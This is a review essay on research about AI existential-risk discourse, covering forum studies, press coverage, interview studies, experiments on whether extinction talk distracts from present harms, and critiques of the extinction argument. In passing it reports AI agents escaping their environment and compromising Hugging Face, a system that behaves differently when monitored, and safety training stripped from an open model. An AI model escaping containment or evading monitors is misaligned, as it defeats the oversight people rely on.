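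Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to learn from observed harms and treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, much as American nuclear regulators revised their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. This works only if the early accidents are survivable. They acknowledge this difficulty, noting that MIRI expects no second chance after losing control of a powerful AI. They also mention the counterargument that most AI failures so far have been gradual and observable, but they leave the question open. The choice between their approach and MIRI's depends largely on the answer.

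### Two years of posts on LessWrong

The online forum LessWrong is a much larger source of existential-risk writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded MIRI, started it, and its users have argued about AI risk for more than a decade. Researchers collected posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the year after. They classified 884 posts to see what had changed.

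The researchers used a program to group the posts and comments by topic, then closely read 20 items from two of the groups, followed by six longer posts. They found two ways of writing about risk. In "abstract" posts, users reason about a future AI that pursues its own goals, as in the thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In "tangible" posts, they discuss people misusing existing systems, for instance to write malware or make bombs. One tangible post described an experiment that removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200.

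To classify the whole collection, the researchers wrote 32 model sentences for each kind of risk and used a small language model to measure how close each post came to them in meaning. Each post received two scores, one for each kind, by the same formula:

score = 0.7 × closest match + 0.3 × average match

Suppose a post's closest match among the tangible sentences is 0.50 and its average match is 0.20, which gives a tangible score of 0.41. If the abstract figures are 0.40 and 0.25, the abstract score is 0.355. The post counts as tangible, with a "lean" of 0.055.

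Three people then classified 40 of the posts by hand. Pairs of coders agreed on an average of 80 per cent of the posts, and the multi-coder kappa was 0.615. The program matched the verdict the coders reached after discussion on 34 of the 40 posts (85 per cent). Because the sample was so small, the program's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent afterwards. The researchers also ran a stricter analysis that dropped the least clear posts and kept 55 per cent of the data. The average lean moved towards tangible risk by 0.044, or 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random post from the later year would lean more towards tangible risk than a random post from the earlier year about 61 times in 100. The researchers call this a medium-to-large effect, but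 it falls between small and medium by the usual rule of thumb, which counts 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

The forum probably changed, though less than the researchers suggest. They write that its focus shifted from what is theoretically possible "toward what is demonstrably real", but about 60 per cent of posts still counted as abstract in the year after ChatGPT.

Part of the change may also come from the method. At least one of the tangible model sentences mentions ChatGPT, which nobody could have written about before it existed. A user who still worried about superintelligence but began using ChatGPT as an example might have moved towards the tangible side without changing their mind. Repeating the analysis without product names would show how much this matters.

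The researchers found a smaller shift when they compared posts from before and after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This comparison adds little, because ChatGPT was already available for more than three months of the earlier period. A single rise in November 2022 would also have produced a difference between the two periods.

Their claim that the forum has no separate camps is weaker still. They report that 94 per cent of the forum's authors wrote both kinds of post if every post is counted, but only 2.3 per cent did if only the clearest are. The first figure can't describe all 454 authors unless many posts had several authors, because 94 per cent would be 427 people and at most about 350 posts counted as tangible. The second figure could mean that people specialise, or that few authors wrote two very clear posts.

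Many existential-risk writers began discussing the dangers of a new product within a year, so even a modest shift is evidence against the view that they ignore new developments. The shift doesn't show that their beliefs changed, because the researchers didn't record how likely anyone thought extinction was.

The two categories also fit recent events less well. The researchers classed danger from an AI's own actions as abstract and misuse by people as tangible. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, so the danger was tangible even though it came from the AI's own actions. Anyone who repeats the study will need to code who or what causes the harm separately from how speculative the harm is.

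### A community and its institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues also include web forums in their broader study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They use this term for a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

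Ahmed and colleagues examine four places where this community forms and works: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they describe a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes career advice and ends up building language models at a technology company. In 2022, grants from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, also expanded the community. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

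The argument explains how an idea gains people who can devote their careers to it, which a close reading of manifestos can't explain. It also gives a reason for caution about expert agreement, because if many researchers learned their views from the same books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

But most new fields recruit students, publish papers and offer prizes. Cancer researchers do all of this, and few people conclude that their findings reflect a peculiar culture. To show what is distinctive about AI safety, Ahmed and colleagues would need to compare it with another field. They mention AI ethics, whose members concentrate on present harms, as a parallel community, but deliberately leave it out of their analysis.

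They also write that understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" its knowledge claims. That understanding helps in deciding how much to rely on the community's word, but it is much less useful for checking a forecast or an experiment, since anyone can compare the forecast with events or repeat the experiment. In an interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed makes the broader claim that narratives about AI help determine which research governments fund. The four sites are poor evidence for that, because none of them is a government.

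### Criticism without a corpus

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) takes a much harsher view of the same community. Grba presents the paper as a "critical overview". It has no defined corpus or coding procedure, so readers can't tell how Grba chose the examples or what would have counted against the conclusions.

Grba argues that three beliefs support one another in existential-risk studies. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Total utilitarians want to maximise well-being across all times and places. Strong longtermists hold that the best choices are those with the best effects in the distant future. Grba says that together these beliefs lead people to give speculative future populations more weight than people suffering now, and that they appeal to wealthy technologists.

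Some of this work usefully identifies what the texts value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, but people can disagree about what that potential is. Someone content with a fair and sustainable society that never leaves Earth may not regret the losses that Bostrom would. Grba is right that a definition based on "potential" depends on a view of the good life.

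Horváthová quotes the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 essay, in which the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Grba's account of this definition is unreliable. It describes existential risk as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth, which leaves out annihilation and makes Bostrom seem worried mainly about failing to expand into space.

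Grba's treatment of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar fault. Bostrom argues that control over resources would help achieve almost any goal, so an AI could seek it without valuing it for its own sake. Grba objects that there is no reason to think software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument may be wrong, but this objection doesn't address it.

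Grba also says that existential-risk scholars are mostly white men from rich countries. A 2023 survey of the LessWrong forum is partly consistent with this. About 89 per cent of the 558 respondents were male and 79 per cent were white, although they were a small share of the forum's users. This is a good reason to ask whose idea of a desirable future the community is defending. It has less bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off, because the answer to that should not depend on who asks.

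The paper then discusses scandals, including Bankman-Fried's fraud and a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996. These may affect how far readers trust the people involved, but they are not evidence about AI. Grba concludes that speculation about AI is "utterly frivolous but not harmless". Calling it frivolous is a claim about the hazard, which Grba supports partly by arguing that nobody can assess the risks of superintelligence without a precise definition of intelligence. But evaluators don't need to agree on such a definition to test whether a model finds security flaws or deceives the people supervising it.

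Grba argues that the community's concern with AI risk serves the industry's interests "intentionally or coincidentally". Here Grba distinguishes effects from intentions, which critics often don't do. Grba also notes that existential-risk studies are not monolithic and draws heavily on critics within the field, including Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp.

### Who speaks for AI in the newspapers

The public learned about existential risk mainly through the press. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a blog post for the University of Nottingham, traces the British coverage. A database search on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" and AI found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Nerlich read these to see who was speaking and what they said.

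The first British article, from 2007, was about a television series on the wonders of future technology. In 2012, the astronomer Martin Rees and others founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". Stephen Hawking joined the debate in 2014. Elon Musk appeared more often from 2015, when *The Times* reported that he had described AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat". The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned of the danger. By June, newspapers were reporting that an adviser to the prime minister had warned that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

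Some of the coverage was more measured. In 2015, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued in *The Guardian* that simple programs running at a huge scale could, like the Ebola virus, be dangerous without being clever. In 2023, even Rees wrote that AI would not mean the death of humanity, though he considered it a threat on the scale of a pandemic.

Nerlich says that the survey only scratches the surface. It also measures attention imperfectly, because the search required the phrase "existential risk" and would miss a piece headed "AI could wipe us out" unless the text also used that term. The growing number of articles therefore reflects wider use of the phrase as well as wider worry.

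Nerlich's list of speakers fits an earlier argument about expertise. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied warnings given by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018. Galanos calls these people "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos also traced their statements into EU, British and US policy documents, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

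The word "largely" matters because AI experts were sometimes involved. Nerlich describes a 2014 article in *The Independent* in which Hawking and three others warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. One of them was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Hawking's name probably attracted most of the readers, but the argument also had an AI expert behind it. Galanos's finding about policy documents is stronger evidence than most discourse studies offer because it follows statements into other texts, though a citation doesn't show that officials would have acted differently without it. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, makes the bolder claim that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to the sense of crisis after ChatGPT.

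Hinton's warning changed the argument about expertise, since nobody could say that a pioneer of neural networks knew little about AI. In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines how Hinton gained that authority. For decades, researchers who built AI from explicit rules competed with "connectionists", who worked on neural networks. Many connectionists avoided the label "AI" because of internal disputes and fear of raising unrealistic expectations. They took the label back once neural networks began to succeed, and Galanos suggests that Hinton's return to it helped make their approach synonymous with AI.

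This history explains why newspapers turned to Hinton in 2023 rather than to a specialist in rule-based systems, but it doesn't make his judgement less informed. Connectionists gained their authority largely because their systems worked, which is usually a good reason to listen to engineers. If a critic rejects warnings from outsiders for lack of expertise and treats warnings from insiders as a product of professional rivalry, nobody is left who could give a credible warning. Galanos does not go that far, but a reader could easily reach that position by combining the two studies.

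A better reason to doubt Hinton is that skill in building neural networks may not extend to forecasting what society will do with them. Other AI researchers may also have different priorities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that existential threat is not what concerns them. But the question asked only for their greatest worry, so it would not reveal whether someone who answered "misinformation" also thought extinction had a five per cent chance.

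*The global governance of … what exactly?* (Schopmans, 2026) extends the question of expertise to international politics. Different expert communities, from computer scientists to civil society groups, have competed to define what AI is, which problems it causes and how governments should respond. Schopmans argues that "AI", as an object of global governance, is a contingent outcome of these struggles, not a neutral problem that existed before them.

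This is convincing as a claim about policy. Governments could have treated facial recognition, chatbots and autonomous weapons as three unrelated subjects, and different advisers might have persuaded them to do so. The dangers do not depend on such choices in the same way. Asbestos, for example, damaged people's lungs long before any regulator had a category for it.

AI differs from asbestos in being what Schopmans's conference paper *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge* calls a "future object". Experts on piracy can count captured ships, whereas experts on superintelligence are discussing something nobody has yet observed, which makes their authority easier to dispute. This difficulty shrinks as systems improve, though, because researchers can now study in real models some of the behaviour that Bostrom could only imagine in 2014.

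### Myth in the British press

In a dissertation, Horváthová used Fairclough's model to examine British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Horváthová asked which accounts of existential risk the articles contained, how journalists constructed those accounts and who promoted them, and concluded that the media help construct technological myths and that economic and social factors influence the story.

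Horváthová uses "myth" as writers such as Roland Barthes do, to mean a way of speaking that removes politics and conflict from its subject. A myth in this sense can be true. For example, a newspaper tells a myth if it reports a real danger as the work of a machine without mentioning the company that built it. Most readers of the title, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, will take the word to mean a falsehood.

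Horváthová encourages that reading by asking in the introduction how far fears of AI are "mere echoes of science fiction" and how far they represent genuine risks. Critical discourse analysis can trace references to *Terminator* and similar films, but it can't determine how far the risks are genuine, and Horváthová's formal research question sensibly leaves that out. A fear that echoes science fiction can also represent a genuine risk, since novelists wrote about atomic bombs before physicists built any.

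Horváthová cites an earlier count by Roe and Perkins, who found that "impending danger" was the most common theme in British headlines about AI in the first five months of 2023, accounting for 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. This helps put a close reading of selected articles in context, since alarm was common but appeared in a minority of headlines. The category is wider than extinction, so the share of headlines about existential risk was probably smaller.

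One of the study's aims is to identify the people behind the discourse, but Horváthová wrongly describes the Future of Life Institute as Bostrom's. Nerlich identifies Max Tegmark as its president and Bostrom as the founding director of a separate organisation, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The two organisations had similar concerns, but treating them as one makes the network look smaller and more centralised than it was.

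### The missing Foucauldian study

No one who has studied existential-risk writing empirically seems to describe their work as Foucauldian. Horváthová mentions Foucault but follows Fairclough. Schopmans asks how experts make a technology "knowable and governable", which sounds close to Foucault, but uses theories from international relations. Ahmed and colleagues study an epistemic culture. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen take their critical perspective from Habermas in *Talking existential risk into being* (2024).

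The gap is surprising, because the subject suits Foucault's question well. In 2012, tabloids could treat a Cambridge research centre as a joke about killer robots, and by 2023 the British government was preparing an international summit on AI risk. A Foucauldian would ask what had to change between those years for the British government to take the subject seriously.

The 2014 article in *The Independent* contains a rhetorical detour of the kind that Jäger and Maier look for. Hawking and three other eminent scientists wrote that it was "tempting to dismiss" highly intelligent machines as science fiction, then called this a mistake. They evidently felt they had to answer the charge of science fiction before making their argument. An analyst could check whether later writers still made the same detour and, if not, when it disappeared.

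Such a study would need a corpus covering the whole period, including articles that mocked or ignored the risk as well as those that took it seriously. Nerlich's 200 articles would be a starting point, but the search phrase favours writers who had already adopted the experts' vocabulary. The analyst would also have to leave open whether the warnings were true. Most people who write about existential-risk discourse already have a firm opinion on that question, which may be one reason the study doesn't exist.

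## Whether the visions are shared and whether the texts have effects

Researchers who analyse texts about AI's future often conclude that a whole country or profession shares the vision they found, or that the vision steers money, laws or public attention. The texts alone can't support either conclusion. Researchers would also have to ask people who didn't write the texts whether they share the vision, and examine what happened after people read the texts.

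### Who holds the visions

Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng interviewed 40 people who work on AI or follow it professionally in Germany, the United States and China. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered what the interviewees understood by AI, how their organisations talked about it and what future they expected. The researchers coded each interview for the vision it described, who promotes that vision and how desirable it is.

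| Country | Industry | Academia | Media | NGOs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

They found three dominant imaginaries in each country, which often conflict. In Germany, one group wants strict European rules to be the country's selling point in a global race. Another, closer to industry, finds those rules too general and puts its hopes in cooperation between companies, universities and foreign partners. A third wants people to think of AI as an ordinary tool under human control. American academics, journalists and NGO staff also favoured the tool view, against the government's talk of dominance and the companies' talk of a key technology for the future. One of them remarked, about sentences that begin "AI will", that "a hammer does nothing".

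The Chinese interviews differ most from the official texts. The government's 2017 plan is confident about AI, and some interviewees did describe AI as a trustworthy solution to crime, inequality and an ageing population. Others in the field were much gloomier than the plan and described China as a superpower that stumbles. One compared making chips to building airplanes, which China has also struggled to do, and another complained that "hot money" had done lasting harm to the industry.

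Richter and the co-authors count the idea that nations are in a race over AI as a dominant imaginary in all three countries, but some of the Americans who described the race thought the idea had caught on because officials and the public understood AI poorly. Interviewees can describe a vision without endorsing it, so an interview study has to distinguish the two. This one gives no count of how many interviewees endorsed each vision and how many only described it.

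The sample has other gaps. The paper lists government among the sectors it covers, but its table of interviews has no government column, so what it reports about governments' visions seems to come largely from people outside government. Chinese journalists declined to be interviewed. The researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts, and all the interviewees were experts of some kind, so the study can't show what the general public wants. Katzenbach also co-wrote the earlier study of four national strategies, so the new study isn't a fully independent check on that one. To the team's credit, the new result makes the earlier picture of one vision per country harder to maintain.

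Written responses to draft laws also show disagreement. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific debates. Different kinds of organisation described their concerns differently, and many also disagreed with the lawmakers. Organisations were split in a similar way, but less sharply, in the European Commission's 2020 consultation. Businesses' concern about AI averaged 3.9 on a five-point scale and NGOs' averaged 4.6, though both groups wanted some mandatory rules.

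Consultations probably exaggerate disagreement, because people who are content with a draft law have little reason to write in. Even so, 302 responses are enough to refute the idea that Europe has a single vision of AI. Bakiner concludes that the imaginaries are plural. This is sensible, but it weakens the concept, because if every interest group can have its own imaginary, "collectively held" means little more than "held by a group".

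The largest study of this kind is by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A program sorted the words into topics according to how people use them. One topic, which the researchers labelled "Existential Risk", centres on "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". They then used the topics as prompts in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 interviewees, half of whom lived in the United States.

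The researchers found three ongoing arguments. The first is whether engineers should build AI from expert rules or let it learn using ever more data and computing power. The second is whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker. The third is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. On the third, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers and seldom weighed one against the other. One interviewee called for regulation and was "very disappointed with the regulators", while another considered the ethics already settled.

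These people belong to one profession but don't share a vision of a desirable future. Many of them did regard the move to ever larger models as inevitable, and one expected humanity to keep pushing for scale "whether that's good or bad". In the other interviews, people in all three countries similarly described a race partly in terms of a fear of being left behind. People seem to widely share an expectation about where AI is going, but Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary also requires that they desire that future. The sociology of expectations may therefore suit this material better.

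That conclusion is tentative. Anthis and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn from people who had signed up for online events about AI, who are probably more impressed by AI than most. One researcher coded all the interviews. The newspaper and Twitter data can show that a topic was common, but not whether the writers believed what they wrote.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

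In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and cites a *Washington Post* article from the following week, in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 already thought that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues.

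In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that these texts have effects. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

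Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If existential-risk headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups for each measure of immediate harm. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

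| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

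Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim predicts, and the only one clearly significant at the usual 0.05 level is an increase. The headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

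The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold. The third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its published figures imply a true effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 points, which rules out a large drop. But the two results are about half a point apart, and chance alone would not easily produce that gap. A difference in procedure may explain the gap, because participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

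Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a person can rate ten problems highly but has limited time to read about them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but their article is mostly about the ratings. The experiments measured people's answers after they read five headlines, and months of alarming news may have a different effect.

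Descriptions of the result vary in strength. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, which is about right. The article's title omits "automatically", and a blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Critics can reply that they were mainly worried about policy and investment, not newspaper readers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from the British House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. It also quotes an argument that existential-risk talk in rich countries intensifies investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. An experiment on the public can't test either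 claim, because it doesn't measure which bills a committee drops for lack of time or which grant applications a foundation rejects. So it was not unreasonable for *WHO and artificial intelligence* to repeat the criticism seven months after the experiments appeared.

This reply is fair, but the critics still have to show that funding, staff or parliamentary time for present harms fell, or grew more slowly than it would have done, because of talk about extinction. That can't be taken for granted, since a donor who pays for research on loss of control might otherwise have given the money to malaria nets, and a government office set up because of one danger may also end up working on the other.

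Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI, argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction competed poorly for the public's attention. It could still have influenced a few dozen officials, which may be enough to affect AI policy.

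### What the lock-in thesis predicts

Bareis and Katzenbach's lock-in thesis holds that visions in national strategies turn into projects and institutions that make it steadily harder to change course. On a loose reading, any government that keeps spending on AI confirms the thesis, but it also implies two predictions that could fail. The first is that a new government that dislikes its predecessor's vision will find it hard to drop, and harder the more has been built on it. The second, which is the only one that separates the effect of the promises from that of the spending, is that countries that made firm promises early will have changed course less than similar countries that didn't.

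The United States is an obvious case of a government reversing its AI policy. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and three days later signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. The reversal did him little political damage. Bareis and Katzenbach expected politicians to lose face if they abandoned a promised AI future, but Trump had campaigned on revoking the order and would have lost face by keeping it.

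This counts against the thesis less than it seems to. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and this one was less than 15 months old, so little had been built on it. The two administrations also agreed that America should lead in AI, and Trump's February 2019 order on AI leadership had stayed in force throughout Biden's term. The 2025 change removed the part of the policy that placed demands on developers, while the part that promoted AI continued. A defender of the thesis could count that continuity as lock-in.

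A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that both parties wanted economic growth and feared China, and would have continued to even if nobody had written a strategy. One small part of Biden's policy outlasted its text, however. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept testing companies' models. Its staff, skills and agreements with companies probably kept it going, since the vision behind it was gone.

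Europe is a harder test because the AI Act is a binding law that took years to negotiate. It came into force in August 2024, and in July 2025 the Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) still described it as a possible template for other countries. Some of those affected had also come to value it. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) drew on interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and the themes that emerged included a "reliable, trustworthy standard" and a preference for EU-wide rules over national ones. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Earlier that year it had announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment in AI.

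The vision of carefully regulated AI had gone further towards becoming law than any other, yet it was open to revision before its main provisions applied, while the commitment to build AI grew. This counts against the stronger version of the thesis, in which the visions themselves lock a country into a path, because the European vision of trustworthy AI was as prominent in official texts as the ambition to compete. It does not rule out a weaker version, in which data centres, careers and fear of rivals make a country slow to leave a path. The wording of a 2018 strategy may have contributed to that slowness, but nobody has measured how much.

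### What a test of cause would need

Claims about effects are common even in studies whose only evidence is texts. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, calls narratives "central drivers" of AI law across borders. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, coded the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, the AI Act and the 2025 voluntary code of practice for the futures they promise and the actors they put in charge. They write that imaginaries help bring about the futures they describe, and quote Bareis and Katzenbach as saying that such visions guide activities and foster investment. Neither paper measured investment. Each time a paper repeats a claim about effects without measuring them, the claim can look better established.

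A test of whether a text had an effect would start with timing. Suppose someone claims that the extinction warnings of spring 2023 led Biden to issue his executive order that October. The warnings came before the order, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came before both, and either could have alarmed the scientists and the White House separately. The researcher would also have to find out when officials began drafting the order, because the warnings can't have caused any part written before them.

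A comparison case helps with the problem of common causes. Take the distraction claim again, with invented numbers. A parliament holds 20 hearings on present harms, such as biased hiring software, in the year before the warnings, and 18 in the year after. That looks like mild distraction. A similar parliament, in a country where the press barely covered the warnings, goes from 20 hearings to 10. The estimated effect of the warnings is the difference between the two changes:

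(18 − 20) − (10 − 20) = +8

On these figures, eight hearings would not have been held without the warnings. The calculation assumes that hearings in both parliaments would have changed by the same amount without the warnings, so the researcher should check that they did so in earlier years. Comparing countries is difficult with AI because the same news reaches almost every capital on the same day. Comparing topics within one parliament, or agencies within one government, may work better.

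Finally, the researcher needs evidence of how the text influenced the decision, such as dated drafts, minutes of meetings, a passage that officials copied, or interviews with the people who drafted the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev suspect that risk narratives narrow policy but admit that they don't know how. Oleart and Flores Moleón point to a possible route in lobbying, on which technology companies spend more in Brussels than any other industry. This spending shows that the companies tried to influence policy, but researchers would need to compare drafts from before and after the companies' meetings with officials to see whether they succeeded.

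The effects of texts are hard to trace even when a government has asked for them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which drew 510, 73 and 326 responses. It found so little evidence of governments using the comments that it concluded officials were not listening. That goes slightly too far, because officials may use a comment without acknowledging it. The American consultation was about AI models that anyone can download, and the anonymous respondents strongly favoured openness. In July 2024 the agency in charge advised against restricting such models for the time being. The comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may already have been leaning that way, and the published record of who wrote in isn't enough to tell which.

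Anthis and colleagues say that their study "does not empirically measure the causal impact of frames", but they suggest how a warning can backfire. As "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" spreads, the call for regulation gets lost, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Altman's remark that Yudkowsky, who has spent years arguing that AI development should slow down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one founder's recollection and may be selective, but Altman helped make the decision, and most claims about effects in this literature lack such a direct source.

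## Studies that judge the hazard itself

Most of the studies described so far claim only to describe what texts contain and what they do. A few also conclude that the argument for extinction fails, or that policymakers need not treat the danger as plausible. Discourse analysts are as free as anyone else to make such claims about the hazard, but the claims need evidence, and in each of these studies the conclusion depends mostly on a single step in the argument.

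### Habermas's three validity claims

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) judge the extinction argument by criteria they take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once. Suppose a woman warns a driver about ice on a bridge. She claims that there is ice (truth), that she believes what she says (truthfulness), and that her warning is proper by the norms she and the driver share (rightness). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, each claim brings an obligation. If the driver doubts that there is ice, she must give him grounds. If he doubts her sincerity, she must show that he can trust her, and if he doubts her right to interfere, she must justify it.

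Habermas called talk that honours these obligations communicative action. In strategic action, speakers have a fixed goal and treat their listeners as means to it. Westerstrand and colleagues hold that a listener may reject a statement as strategic if it fails any one of the three tests. That rule is sensible for deciding whom to cooperate with, but only the test of truth bears on the hazard. A woman who warns a driver about ice on a bridge may be right even if she dislikes him and hopes to make him late.

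Foucault could leave that test out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the thinkers who saw reason as little more than a product of a particular history and culture, a view Habermas opposed for decades. For Habermas, a claim is valid if it would survive an open exchange of reasons, so an analyst who asks whether a claim is valid has to examine the reasons for it. Westerstrand and colleagues therefore have to say whether people are right to take extinction seriously, as well as describe how they came to do so. This makes their study franker than many but also harder to do, because Habermas's theory requires them to look for grounds and provides no knowledge of machines.

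### Whether a machine could have a mind

Westerstrand and colleagues define their target narrowly. What they call the Existential Threat Argument holds that people can, and perhaps inevitably will, develop AGI that surpasses human intelligence, and that it could lead to extinction if they fail to control it. Other ways in which AI might threaten humanity fall outside the definition. To test the argument's truth, they look for what it presupposes, and their case runs roughly like this:

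1. The extinction argument presupposes that people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves.
2. That presupposition depends on reducing mind to matter. If the brain's physical organisation produces the mind, engineers who copied that organisation would produce a mind too.
3. The reduction is confused. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call the underlying error the mereological fallacy, which credits a part with what only the whole can do. A person sees, for example, and a brain does not.
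4. Understanding comes from living in a body among other people, whereas a language model only calculates which words are likely to occur together.
5. So the presupposition is illogical, and the extinction argument fails the test of truth.

None of these steps depends on how people talk about AI. Discourse theory led Westerstrand and colleagues to ask the question, but they draw their answer from Bennett and Hacker and from phenomenologists such as Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty.

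The weakest part of Westerstrand and colleagues' critique is the claim that the extinction argument depends on reducing mind to matter. Engineers can build a machine that does a job well without explaining how people do it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, although nobody had reduced a grandmaster's understanding to physics. The 2008 financial crisis, which Westerstrand and colleagues challenge the reader to explain in physical terms, brought down banks even though nobody can explain it that way.

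They also write of "consciousness/intelligence" as if the two always went together. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, calls this a common confusion and blames it for the belief that a conscious AI would necessarily threaten humanity. VanRullen's definition of an existential threat requires a system to have both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, of eradicating humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that can tell when people are monitoring it and adapts its behaviour accordingly, which could be dangerous even if it has no experiences. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, treats the question of sentience as "completely irrelevant to the potential danger".

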